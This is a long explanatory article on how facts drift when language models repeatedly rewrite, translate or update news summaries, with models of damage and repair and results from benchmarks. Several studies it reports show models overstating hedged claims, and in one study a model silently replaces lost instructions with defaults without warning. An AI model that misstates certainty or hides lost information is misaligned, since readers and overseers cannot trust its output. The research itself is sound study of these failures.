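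In a smaller test that is closer to what happens to a news summary, the researchers had the models rephrase 30 of the BBC passages in English over 100 rounds, again telling them to keep all the meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original, while precision fell more steadily and hadn't clearly levelled off by the last round. Llama alone preserved the facts best, and chains that mixed Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 9B did worst. In the translation chains, though, adding Gemma had slightly slowed the early loss, so mixing models had no consistent effect.

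All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their trouble with Thai is also weak evidence of how well a model condenses English news, because translation and summarisation are different tasks. The rephrasing test avoids that problem, but it used only 30 passages.

### Temperature and stricter instructions

A model's temperature setting controls how often it chooses a word other than the most probable one. Near zero, it almost always takes the most probable word, and its output varies more at higher settings.

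Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate 30 of the news passages into French and back at five temperatures. At a temperature near zero, precision dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At 1.0, the highest setting, it fell fastest and was still falling at the end. One passage reported fines for the English and Irish football associations after the crowd booed the national anthems before a match. After 100 rounds near zero, the passage still mentioned the booing. In the 0.75 version, the anthems themselves had been "deemed offensive", and in the 1.0 version the only reason given was unspecified "incidents".

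In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase the opening sentences of BBC articles, book summaries and film scripts 50 times. When the models always chose the most probable word, they soon repeated a sentence exactly or alternated between a few versions. At a higher temperature, they kept producing new wording.

A sentence can become stable across rewrites and still be wrong. Given "We begin with a prologue", Llama replaced "We" with "The story" in the first round, then alternated between "The story" and "The narrative" without ever returning to "We". This change is harmless, but a hedge dropped in one round could also never return. Geng and colleagues measured wording and similarity, and did not check whether the claims were still true.

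Belem and colleagues found that always taking the most probable word, the lowest-temperature setting, made changes in certainty 9% to 20% more common in single rewrites, depending on the model. Most of the extra changes were increases in certainty. Low temperature reduces random errors, but it can't correct a model whose most probable wording is already too confident.

Stricter instructions helped preserve facts in both studies. Mohamed and colleagues tested a bare request to translate, their normal instruction, and a longer one that forbade the model to add, omit or modify any details. The model preserved the facts best with the longer instruction and worst with the bare request.

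Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts, one after another: keep the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't change the certainty. Together, these reduced the share of outputs with altered certainty from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. Only the last instruction brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. An editor who wants a model to keep hedges should ask for that specifically, but should still expect many to change.

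### Dropped, added and altered claims

The scores from these experiments look comparable but measure different things. The next table shows which changes each one could detect.

| Starting text | Task at each step | Dropped claims | Added claims | Altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside article | Share the important parts | Counted | Not counted | Not counted separately |
| BuzzFeed articles | Rewrite in a given style | Lower the score | Mostly invisible | Lower the score |
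| BBC passages | Translate or rephrase, keeping everything | Mostly invisible | Lower the score | Lower the score |

The 34% of items left in the Riverside chains measures retention, while the 4% reached in the mixed translation chains measures precision, so comparing them doesn't show that translation is eight times as harmful. A translation could keep the length and most of the topics of its original while getting nearly every claim wrong.

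Together, the experiments suggest that the task influences which errors dominate. The model mostly dropped claims when it had to select among them, and its additions and alterations show up only in a close reading of the final texts. When it had to keep everything, it mostly altered claims, and the altered text went on to the next round at full length. A chain of news summaries combines both demands, since each writer has to shorten the text and restate what is left. Counting only the missing facts would overlook errors like the misplaced 40%.

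### How much of the loss the instructions invited

In the Riverside chains, the model was told 100 times to share the important parts, which implies leaving something out. Dropping minor details was therefore not a failure, but presenting a councillor's opinion as fact was, because the instruction didn't ask for that. The translation and rephrasing chains give better evidence of unrequested changes, since their instructions explicitly prohibited them.

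None of the three experiments included a control summary written directly from the article at the same length. If a 50-word summary written directly from the Riverside article also kept about nine of the 26 items, the length limit alone would explain how many items the chain of rewrites lost.

Translation and paraphrasing shouldn't shorten a text much, so the first round can serve as a rough control, and any errors introduced after it come from repetition. The radiology chains of Belem and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that repetition does harm, because the share of sentences with inflated certainty doubled between the first round and the fifth. However, these chains used single sentences from medical reports, and in a news summary the sentences around a claim might help to preserve it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) also uses controls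 to separate losses over a chain from losses in a single message, but its agents hand over knowledge about interactive tasks, not news.

### Chains with newer models

The more recent chains use better models than the translation experiment did, but mostly small, cheap ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara used only Gemini 3.0 Flash, and Belem and colleagues used models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o-mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, and still found that some sentences reappeared word for word.

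Belem and colleagues tested larger models only on single rewrites, and size made little difference on the radiology sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 17.4% of them, compared with 19.9% for Haiku 4.5. The full GPT-5.4 did so for 16.2%, compared with 20.8% for the nano version. After the first rewrite, a chain of larger models would therefore have nearly as many inflated claims, but single rewrites can't show whether that number would also double by the fifth round.

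## Why errors build up, and when they level off

Repeated rewriting can double the number of overstated claims within five rounds, but the number can't keep doubling forever. How far errors spread depends mainly on how often a revision introduces an error into an accurate claim and how often it corrects an inaccurate one.

### Damage and repair

Let e(t) be the share of claims that are wrong or missing after t revisions. In each revision, the model damages a sound claim with probability b and repairs a damaged one with probability c. The share after the next revision is:

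e(t+1) = e(t) × (1 − c) + (1 − e(t)) × b

The first part covers damaged claims that the model failed to repair, and the second covers sound claims that it has just damaged. The share stops changing when repairs and new damage balance, which happens at:

long-run share = b / (b + c)

Each revision multiplies the share's distance from this level by 1 − b − c, so the share settles quickly when these rates are high. The table starts from a perfect summary and sets b at 0.03. All its rates are illustrative.

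| Repair rate c | After 1 revision | After 3 | After 10 | After 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 9% | 26% | 46% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 8% | 21% | 30% | 38% |
| 0.30 | 3% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

After three revisions, the three cases are less than three percentage points apart, which is hardly enough to distinguish a process that will level off at 9% from one that will eventually damage everything. A repair rate of 0.30 may also be too high, since Xie and Ni's system repaired very little even when it had the article.

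The long-run level is also a break-even point. With b at 0.03 and c at 0.30, a revision improves the average summary if more than 9% of its claims are wrong, and makes it worse if fewer are. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 claims are right. One revision damages about 28 of the 950 and repairs 15 of the other 50, so the number of errors rises even though the repair rate is ten times the damage rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for models that already answer most questions correctly. If both rates stay the same, an extra round of revision is therefore riskier for a good draft than for a bad one.

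Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation for models that correct their own answers. They estimated both rates from a single round of correction and used them to predict the accuracy of later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five real rounds across tasks that included mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Accuracy converged on the same value even when they changed the initial accuracy. When they added a perfect checker, which protected every right answer (b = 0), accuracy rose towards 100%.

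The eight models in these tests are now old, with the newest from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5. The researchers repeated the original question in every round, so the test is comparable to revising with the article in view. Other researchers have independently reached the same equation. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) separates the two rates in a similar way and reports that Liu and Meng built them into a model of repeated self-revision in the same year.

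For summaries, the equation relies on several assumptions:

- Both rates stay the same in every round.
- All sound claims are equally easy to damage, and all damaged claims are equally easy to repair.
- The list of claims is fixed, so the model never invents a new one.

The second assumption is doubtful even when the article is available. Checking each claim in a summary against the article can reveal altered claims but not omitted ones, so altered claims should be easier to repair. Invented claims must be counted separately because each one adds to the total.

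### Why repair needs the article

Suppose two newspapers cover the Harwick closure. In one article, police say a lorry may have struck the bridge; in the other, they say it did. A model summarises each article as "Police said a lorry struck the bridge in March." The next model receives the same sentence in both cases, so its output can't depend on which article the sentence came from. If it happens to add "may have", it corrects the first summary but introduces an error into the second.

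Information theory states this limit as the data processing inequality. If A is the article, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are successive summaries, each made only from the one before, then:

I(A; S₃) ≤ I(A; S₂) ≤ I(A; S₁)

Here I(A; S) is the amount of information a summary gives about the article. It can stay the same, for example if the model copies the text exactly, but it can't increase.

Geng and colleagues give a closely related result for rewriting. Let X be the probabilities of the different summaries that could come from one article, Y the same for another article, and P the model's probabilities of turning each text into each other text. Then:

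D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. Rewriting the two articles again can make them harder to tell apart, but not easier.

More varied wording doesn't remove this limit. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase BBC paragraphs 50 times, each chain produced an average of 24 different sentences for every sentence in the original, but this variety added no information about the article.

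The inequality leaves room for some repairs. If a summary gives the result of a vote by nine councillors as 6–2, a model could detect that the numbers don't add up unless someone abstained. A model could also use its training to correct a misspelling of Jean-Claude Juncker's name from an earlier rewrite, without seeing the article. It couldn't do the same for an engineer in Harwick, or for anyone who first appeared in the news after its training ended. So c should be close to zero for fresh local news when the models in the chain can't see the article.

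Giving the model the article removes the limit, because each revision starts with all the original information. Any remaining error is then one the model overlooked or misunderstood.

### How losses can slow without any repair

The losses in Ghafouri and Ferrara's news chains nearly stopped after the early steps, although the equation predicts that a chain with no repairs eventually loses everything. Differences between claims could explain why the losses slowed, since place names lasted far longer than hedges.

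Suppose half the claims survive each rewrite with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.70. On average, the first rewrite preserves 84.5% of all the claims. The table compares this mixture with a set of claims that all survive each rewrite with probability 0.845.

| Rewrites | Left from the mixture | Left at a constant 84.5% per rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 56% | 43% |
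| 10 | 47% | 19% |
| 20 | 41% | 3% |

The fragile claims are lost first. After ten rewrites, 97% of the remaining claims are from the sturdy half, so the loss slows even though the model has not repaired any claims or become less likely to lose a given one. The loss continues even when it can look level on a graph: only 30% of the claims remain after 50 rewrites, and 18% after 100.

The number of accurate claims in a summary can level off either because the remaining claims are less likely to be lost or because revisions restore claims as fast as they remove others. The total can look the same in both cases, but tracking each claim across versions can distinguish them. If revisions are restoring claims, some should disappear and later return while others go missing. If the remaining claims are just less likely to be lost, the same ones should appear in version after version. Starting from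 a faulty summary would also help distinguish the two cases, because only a process that repairs errors can improve it.

### Texts that stop changing

Geng and colleagues study how the wording changes by treating repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, in which each state is a possible text and the probabilities for the next text depend only on the current one. A text the model always returns unchanged is a fixed point, and a group of texts it alternates between is a cycle.

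In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed points by having GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. In every round, the model received the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract, with instructions to improve the writing but preserve all claims, methods, results and numbers.

They measured each change by edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. At temperature zero, the first revision changed an average of 5.9% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. At the default temperature, a simple curve described the shrinking edits well:

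edit size = 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

Here, e is the constant equal to about 2.718, and t is the number of earlier revisions. In each round, the part of the edit above the 0.7% floor shrank to about 40% of its size in the round before.

All 50 runs at temperature zero produced the same version twice in a row at some point, as did 47 of the 50 at the default temperature. But 19 of those 47 were changing again by the last revision, so a text that stayed the same for one round could still change later.

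The chains that Geng and colleagues ran were much less settled. GPT-4o-mini rephrased the opening sentences of 150 BBC articles over 500 rounds, with some randomness in its choice of words. In the last 50 rounds, 76% of the chains still produced at least one sentence new to that chain. The researchers also used the first half of each chain to estimate the chance of moving from one common sentence to another, then predicted how often each sentence would appear in the second half. These predictions were less accurate than assuming the same frequencies as in the first half.

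The instructions may account for much of the difference between the two studies. A model told to rephrase a sentence has to change it, while a model told to improve an abstract can leave it alone once it finds nothing to improve. The models also differed in ability. Neither experiment required the text to get shorter, as it usually does in a chain of news summaries.

### Attractors

The exact wording can keep changing while the general character of a text settles. An attractor is a state that chains tend to approach from many starting points. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors in how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. They started chains from 20 human-written texts and ran each chain for 50 steps. Depending on the chain, the models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

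For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it began, so the attraction is as strong as possible. If s is 1, differences between the starting texts persist. For slopes in between, the attractor is at I / (1 − s), the value at which a text would end where it started. With I at 40 words and s at 0.2, a 200-word text would end at 80 words, and a 50-word text would stay at 50.

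The damage-and-repair equation has the same linear form, with I = b and s = 1 − b − c. Its attractor, b / (b + c), is the long-run share of damaged claims.

Attraction was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length. None of the four properties measures factual accuracy, but some of them could affect which facts are kept. If chains tend towards simpler language, for example, technical qualifications may be lost. Ghafouri and Ferrara's sweetener texts are an example of a strong attractor for certainty, since all ten groups ended close to the same score.

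### The claim that drift reaches an equilibrium

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift in long interactions settles at a limited level, and that reminders can lower that level. They studied conversations in which a model had to keep to its original goal. In one test, it had to write three formal bullet points despite later requests to sound chattier and add anecdotes. In another, models played customers who were shopping or booking flights.

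The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the next word with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two as their measure of drift. Over about eight to ten turns, it fluctuated but didn't keep growing. They then fitted a line relating the change in drift to its current level:

change in drift = p + q × current drift

When q is negative, drift tends to move toward a balance point of −p/q, falling if it is above that point and rising if it is below. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated balance point was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. In some cases, drift increased again after a reminder.

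This is weak evidence of a force pulling the model back to its goal. Random variation also produces a negative q, because an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Ten turns are also too few to rule out slow growth. And the measure would count a correct answer as drift if GPT-4.1 assigned it a low probability.

The models could also see the whole conversation, so the setting is closer to revising with the article in view than to chained rewriting. Repeating the user's goal helped because the goal was still known. The equivalent in a chain of news summaries would be supplying the article again. A reminder to "stay faithful" would not restore a missing claim.

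### A stable text can be wrong

A text that has stopped changing can still contain errors. In the damage-and-repair equation, its damage rate and repair rate are both zero, so the formula for the long-run share is undefined. The share of damaged claims stays where it was when the editing stopped, whether that was 5% or 50%.

Wu and colleagues suggest stopping revision once the edits have stayed small for consecutive rounds. That saves computation, but it doesn't replace a check against the source. They had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge the quality of ten of their runs. It preferred the final version every time and gave every version full marks for technical fidelity. Ten abstracts are a small sample, and with every score at the maximum, the ratings can't show whether a hedge became slightly stronger. Still, the result suggests that a recent model can polish a text repeatedly without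 obvious damage when its instructions protect the content.

### A test on documents in 52 fields

Testing the equation's predictions requires a long series of measurements, and the best available one comes from document editing. In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 fields of work, including coding, crystallography and music notation. It doesn't test summarising, and its tasks don't require documents to be shortened.

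Each task has an edit and an instruction that reverses it, such as splitting a file into parts and then merging them again. If the model does both perfectly, the document returns to its original state, so the researchers can score the result without a human-written answer. A program for each field compares the content with the original and ignores superficial formatting. An edit and its reversal make one round trip, which counts as two interactions, and the main experiment has ten round trips. The model always works from the latest version of the document, so an error in one round trip carries over to the next.

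GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after two interactions (one round trip) and 71.5% after 20. If it had kept losing content at its initial rate, its final score would have been 0.943¹⁰, or 56%. Instead, the loss slowed steadily, from 5.7% of the content in the first round trip to less than 1% of the remaining content in the last.

The researchers also ran a longer test with 100 interactions. The next table compares GPT 5.4's scores in that test with three calculated curves. The second curve uses b = 0.057 and c = 0.111 per round trip, chosen to match the first and last scores of the main experiment. The third curve assumes that there are no repairs, and that 74% of the content has a 0.995 probability of surviving each round trip while the rest has a 0.79 probability. These values were chosen to fit the long test.

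| Interactions | Measured score | Constant loss | Damage and repair | Mixed sturdiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.7% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 72.9% | 56% | 71% | 73% |
| 50 | 66.2% | 23% | 66% | 65% |
| 100 | 58.7% | 5% | 66% | 58% |

The constant-loss model is clearly wrong. The damage-and-repair model fits well for the first 50 interactions, but then its prediction levels off at 66% while the real score keeps falling. The mixed-sturdiness model stays within two points of the real score throughout. Its better fit doesn't prove it right, because it has three adjustable numbers instead of two and was fitted with the later scores available. But the information argument also counts against a repair rate as high as 0.11, because the language model doesn't get the original document back.

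Some kinds of documents degrade less than others. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from May 2026, reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python code, while the strongest models lost roughly 19% to 34% across all fields. Longer documents also fared worse. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

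The longer test may exaggerate the slowdown because the researchers reused the same edits after the first 20 interactions. Content that has survived an edit once may be more likely to survive it again, so new edits might have caused more damage.

### What the average hides

About 80% of GPT 5.4's total loss came from round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, so the smooth curves don't mean that every document loses a little in each round. About 14% of its runs had such a failure in the first round trip, and 55% had at least one by the tenth. If every run had faced the same 14% risk each time, about 78% would have had one by the tenth, which is another sign that some documents are more fragile than others.

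When errors come in bursts, the damage-and-repair equation can still describe the average, but not a typical summary. An average damage rate of 26% could mean that about a quarter of the claims in every summary are wrong, or that about a quarter of the summaries are almost entirely wrong and the rest have no errors. An editor who checks a few summaries would probably notice the problem in the first case but could easily miss it in the second.

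The kind of damage also changed with the model. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but got it wrong. If the same holds for news summaries, counting deleted facts will miss a larger share of the damage as models improve.

### How far the results apply to news summaries

News summaries are much shorter than the documents in DELEGATE-52, so revising them should cause less loss. The benchmark also surrounds each document with irrelevant files, and removing those files raised GPT 5.4's score after 20 interactions from 71.5% to 77.8%. But the benchmark's edits are reversible and have precise instructions, whereas a model asked to shorten a summary has to decide what to remove and can't put it back later.

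The score doesn't measure whether the model followed the editing instructions. A model that ignored both and returned the document unchanged would score 100%. If the model skipped some edits, the score could overstate how well it preserves content when it does edit.

Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops. Checking against the original can lower b by rejecting a bad edit, or raise c by prompting a repair. The benchmark's simple tools, which let models run code and write files, didn't help, and GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with them after 20 interactions.

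Newer models may do considerably better. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, scored almost 57 points higher. The published results stop with models from early 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Wu and colleagues used the later GPT-5.5, but their light edits to short abstracts were a much easier task, so their experiment doesn't show how that model would score on DELEGATE-52.

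## Updating a summary as the story changes

Early reports of a disaster or a crime contain many provisional claims, and later reports raise the death toll, clear a suspect or give a different cause. If a summary repeats a claim from Tuesday's report, that claim may be wrong by Friday, even if the summary was faithful when it was written. An edit then has to correct the claim without introducing errors into the claims around it.

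### One correction, two ways to fail

Suppose that the Harwick paper publishes a second report on Friday. Engineers have ruled out a lorry strike, though they still don't know what caused the cracks. The summary on the paper's website dates from Tuesday:

> Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street bridge because engineers had found cracks in two of its eight supports. Police said a lorry may have struck the bridge in March. Repairs are expected to cost £4.1 million.

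All five claims in this summary were faithful to Tuesday's article. Friday's report makes the claim about the lorry out of date, but the other four still hold. The table shows three possible updates.

| Updated summary | Stale claim corrected | Sound claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| The Tuesday text, unchanged | 0 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| "Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street bridge over a suspected lorry strike, which engineers have now ruled out. Repairs are expected to cost £4.1 million." | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 |
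| The Tuesday text, with its second sentence replaced by "Engineers have ruled out a lorry strike, which police had suggested." | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |

The second update includes the latest news, but it no longer mentions the cracks and it changes the reason for the closure. Readers will conclude that the council closed a structurally sound bridge by mistake.

The stale sentence is also hard for a checker to catch. The police did say that a lorry may have struck the bridge, and Tuesday's article still supports the sentence word for word, so a checker that accepts support from either report will pass it. To catch it, a checker has to identify which report came later and detect that the later report overturns the police's suggestion.

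### Stale answers about live news

There seems to be no documented case of a continuously updated news summary that kept a superseded claim. The closest cases involve assistants answering questions. ChatGPT's answer to Yle was that Francis was still Pope, and Copilot and Gemini gave two Dutch broadcasters the same answer, according to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*.

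After the United States attacked Caracas in January 2026, a chatbot told the magazine Wired that there had been no invasion and that Nicolás Maduro had not been captured. Wired attributed this to the cutoff date of the model's training data. But Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* reports that ChatGPT got the same question right two days after the attack, because it searched the web first.

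Bloomberg has corrected or withdrawn some of its AI summaries. The known example, reported by The Washington Times (2025), wrongly said from the start that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. None of these cases shows what a model does when given both an old summary and a new report that overturns part of it.

### Three ways to bring in a new report

| Method | What the model reads | Main risk |
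|---|---|---|
| Writing afresh | Every report so far | It may use the older version of a fact or spoil a sound claim |
| Local editing | Every report and the old summary | It may overlook a stale claim |
| Rolling summary | The old summary and the new report | It can't recover anything the old summary left out |

A model that rewrites a summary from scratch reads both the old and the new version of a fact, and can choose the wrong one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested this with questions about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. When small models received an old and a new passage of the same kind, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated, compared with 2% to 19% when they received only the new one. Adding dates to the passages improved results by at most four percentage points. Five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers only 0% to 5% of the time, but models can't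 learn about breaking news from training, so those lower rates may not apply to a developing story.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced an unrelated statement in a model's input with an obsolete version of the fact being asked about. Whenever this turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had chosen the obsolete value. However, the obsolete values often matched common knowledge, and the invented updates contradicted it. An early death toll is no more likely to match common knowledge than a later one. The paper suggests marking superseded facts as inactive, and a newsroom could do the same with its earlier reports.

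Researchers have studied local editing for some years. In *FRUIT*, Logan, Passos and colleagues (2021) built a collection of more than 170,000 examples from pairs of Wikipedia snapshots, in which a system had to update an existing article using new evidence. Xie and Ni's prompt for correcting news summaries is similar, and its three worked examples replace a place, an attribute and a date. A withdrawn suspicion is harder to edit because there may be nothing to put in its place, as with Friday's report, which gives no new cause for the cracks.

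### A benchmark of invented timelines

In June 2026, Zou and colleagues released StreamSum, a benchmark for updating summaries. They started with real news articles and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a timeline of four or five invented reports around each one. The early reports are plausible but incomplete, and the later ones overturn a central point. In one timeline, two missing backpackers are feared caught in floodwater, then turn up alive on higher ground. In another, investigators first blame a data breach on a lone criminal and later on a group linked to foreign intelligence.

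Claude also wrote a reference summary of how each story ended. The researchers used AlignScore to favour timelines whose reference summary had strong support in the full set of reports but weak support in the early ones. A second model, MiniMax-M2.5, then checked the timelines and their AlignScore results for realism and consistency, and removed near-duplicates. This left 2,000 timelines for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing. In the test set, 235 timelines reverse an outcome and 206 change a number, but only 19 change who was responsible.

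For each test, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, summarised the first half of the timeline. The other methods then had to update that summary using all the reports.

### Blanking out the stale words

Zou and colleagues' own method, Detect-Remask-Repair, uses a masked diffusion language model. Such a model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. The method has three steps:

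1. **Detect.** A classifier compares the old summary with all the reports and scores each token for how likely it is to need changing.
2. **Remask.** The system replaces the highest-scoring tokens with blanks. On StreamSum it blanks 64, which is more than half of a typical summary.
3. **Repair.** The diffusion model fills the blanks, using the reports and the words that remain. It can't change anything outside the blanks, though it may put the original word back.

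Training the classifier required examples of wrong words, and human labels are expensive. The researchers therefore hid parts of an article and its summary, then had the diffusion model fill some of the gaps in the summary from the remaining text. Its guesses were fluent, but some were wrong. The researchers labelled a word as wrong if it differed from the original summary, so a good paraphrase also counted as an error.

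One repaired summary concerns an awards ceremony for online casinos. The method correctly changed the voting deadline from 18 to 25 June and the location from Vienna to Amsterdam, and added the winner. It also dropped a sentence about combining the public vote with community members' votes, although nothing in the published extract of the reports suggests that this had changed.

Which words the method blanks out may matter less than its name suggests. When Zou and colleagues placed the blanks at random in DialogSum, a collection of conversations, they still got about four-fifths of the improvement in AlignScore, though the random blanks changed more of the text.

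### Full rewriting was the most faithful

The next table gives the main results on StreamSum. AlignScore measures how well the full set of reports supports the summary, and "text changed" is the edit distance between the old and new summaries divided by the length of the longer one.

| Method | AlignScore | Text changed | Time per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old summary, unchanged | 0.543 | 0% | – |
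| One-step repair | 0.635 | 36% | 0.3 seconds |
| Iterative repair, 32 steps | 0.690 | 31% | 7.7 seconds |
| Detect, Critique, Refine | 0.717 | 27% | 9.5 seconds |
| Full rewriting | 0.860 | 87% | 7.7 seconds |

Full rewriting was by far the most faithful method and took no longer than iterative repair. Detect, Critique, Refine, the critique-and-revise method from 2024, also beat iterative repair while changing less of the text. The diffusion method's clearest advantage was the speed of its one-step version, but that version's summaries were less similar in meaning to the references (a score of 0.34) than the unchanged summaries were (0.49).

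Another version generated several one-step repairs and kept the one with the highest AlignScore. It reached 0.784, but this figure is inflated because AlignScore was used both to select the repair and to evaluate it. An outdated sentence can also score well, because the full set of reports includes superseded ones that may still support it.

A small human check avoids these problems. One of the researchers read summaries of ten StreamSum timelines without knowing which method had produced them. The old summaries had an average of 3.7 outdated claims each, the iteratively repaired ones had 1.7, and the full rewrites had none. Every full rewrite was completely supported, compared with three of the ten repaired summaries. The check didn't count omissions, so a rewrite could have dropped accurate claims without penalty.

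Edit distance counts a changed word even when the claim stays the same, so the 87% figure doesn't show that full rewriting damaged those claims either. On DialogSum, full rewriting changed 77% of the text and iterative repair changed 9%, yet a judge model gave them almost the same rating for preserving supported content, 1.76 and 1.80 out of 2. The difference in wording still matters to a reader who wants to see what has changed.

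The DialogSum results also show a tradeoff between stale and unsupported claims. According to the same judge, full rewriting left 0.04 stale claims per summary, compared with 0.63 after repair, but introduced 0.49 unsupported claims, compared with 0.33. Full rewriting scored slightly lower on AlignScore than leaving the summaries unchanged (0.826 against 0.851). Most of the unchanged summaries were still accurate, because the second half of a conversation seldom overturns the first, so a rewrite had few errors to correct and could introduce new ones. Repairing only the quarter of summaries that the classifier rated most at risk gave an AlignScore of 0.879, compared with 0.858 for repairing all of them.

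The best method therefore depends on how much of the story has changed. If the missing backpackers turn up alive, most sentences in the summary need to change, so a full rewrite is better. If only the repair cost has risen, replacing one number is enough. StreamSum mostly contains large reversals, which favours rewriting. Its reports are also invented, with one dominant revision per story, whereas real reports often conflict with no clear sign of which is right.

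### Rolling summaries

With a rolling summary, the model updates its last summary using only the new material:

S(t) = C(S(t−1), new material)

S(t) is the summary after update t, and C is the model that combines and compresses the two texts. The formula doesn't include the earlier reports, so the model depends on the last summary for anything older than the new update. The limit on chained rewriting therefore still applies to older claims, even though each update brings in new information.

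A later report can make a minor detail important after the summary has left it out. The Harwick summary omits the 6–3 vote to close the bridge. Suppose two councillors in the majority now say they have changed their minds. Anyone with Tuesday's article can work out that a new vote could go 5–4 to reopen the bridge, but a model with only the summary can't.

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of summarising 100 recent books with GPT-4. In the first, the model read each book in sections and updated a single rolling summary as it went. In the second, it summarised each section separately and then merged the summaries in stages. Annotators marked 840 passages as confusing in the rolling summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The rolling summaries more often mentioned a person without saying who it was, or an action without giving the reason for it. But annotators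 preferred the rolling summaries' level of detail in 83% of comparisons.

Claude 2's rolling summaries had fewer such problems when it updated them less often. The share of sentences free of them rose from 78.6% when it read about 2,000 tokens at a time (roughly 93 sections for an average book) to 90.9% when it read 88,000 (three sections). However, the summaries with fewer updates tended to concentrate on the end of a book, and one left out the entire story of a family's first generation.

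The experiment used models from 2023 and measured coherence, not faithfulness. It also summarized books, whose later chapters mostly add to earlier ones, while later news reports often correct earlier ones. The results suggest that frequent updates make a summary harder to follow, but they don't show how often a rolling summary keeps an outdated claim.

### AI agents that compress their own history

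The most recent evidence on rolling summaries comes from AI agents. During a long task, an agent's record of instructions, actions and results can grow longer than its model can read at once. When it does, the agent replaces the older part of the record with a summary, and later merges that summary into the next one.

Most agents keep the full record in storage, but using it is expensive. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, estimate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Fifty news reports of 800 words each come to only about 53,000 tokens, which would cost about 53 cents to read at the same price, and writing the summary would add almost nothing. A newsroom therefore has much less reason to stop using the earlier reports.

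Exact details are among the first things lost when a model compresses text. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 invented facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length. The model could then answer only 8 of 20 questions about them. It responded to the other 12 that it lacked the information, and it never gave a wrong figure. The 40% success rate is unstable, because the same model scored 0% in another of their tests after much milder compression.

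Lost instructions were harder to notice. The researchers placed 20 unusual requirements in a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. After one round of compression 91% of them remained, after two rounds 62%, and after three 46%. The model replaced the lost ones with ordinary defaults and gave no warning. A news summary could similarly describe a bridge as "closed" when it is closed to cars but open to cyclists. Repeated compression may not explain the whole decline, because the summaries also became a smaller fraction of the record with each round, and the researchers did not compare them with summaries written directly from the full record.

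New information can also lose influence once it is merged into a summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's choice of next action with the choice it would make given its full history. The gap was 0.149 when the agent had the old summary plus the new material word for word, 0.233 when the new material had been merged into the summary, and 0.289 when the new material was missing. Merging kept only about 40% of the new material's effect. If news summaries behave similarly, a correction like Friday's could be too weak to affect the next version.

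### Checking each entry against stored text

A summary can also keep an instruction but change its meaning. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, analysed 35 failed runs by an agent that used apps on a user's behalf. In 29 of them, the mistake followed a specific entry in the agent's summary, and in 15 the entry had changed the meaning of the task. One user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the list, so the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

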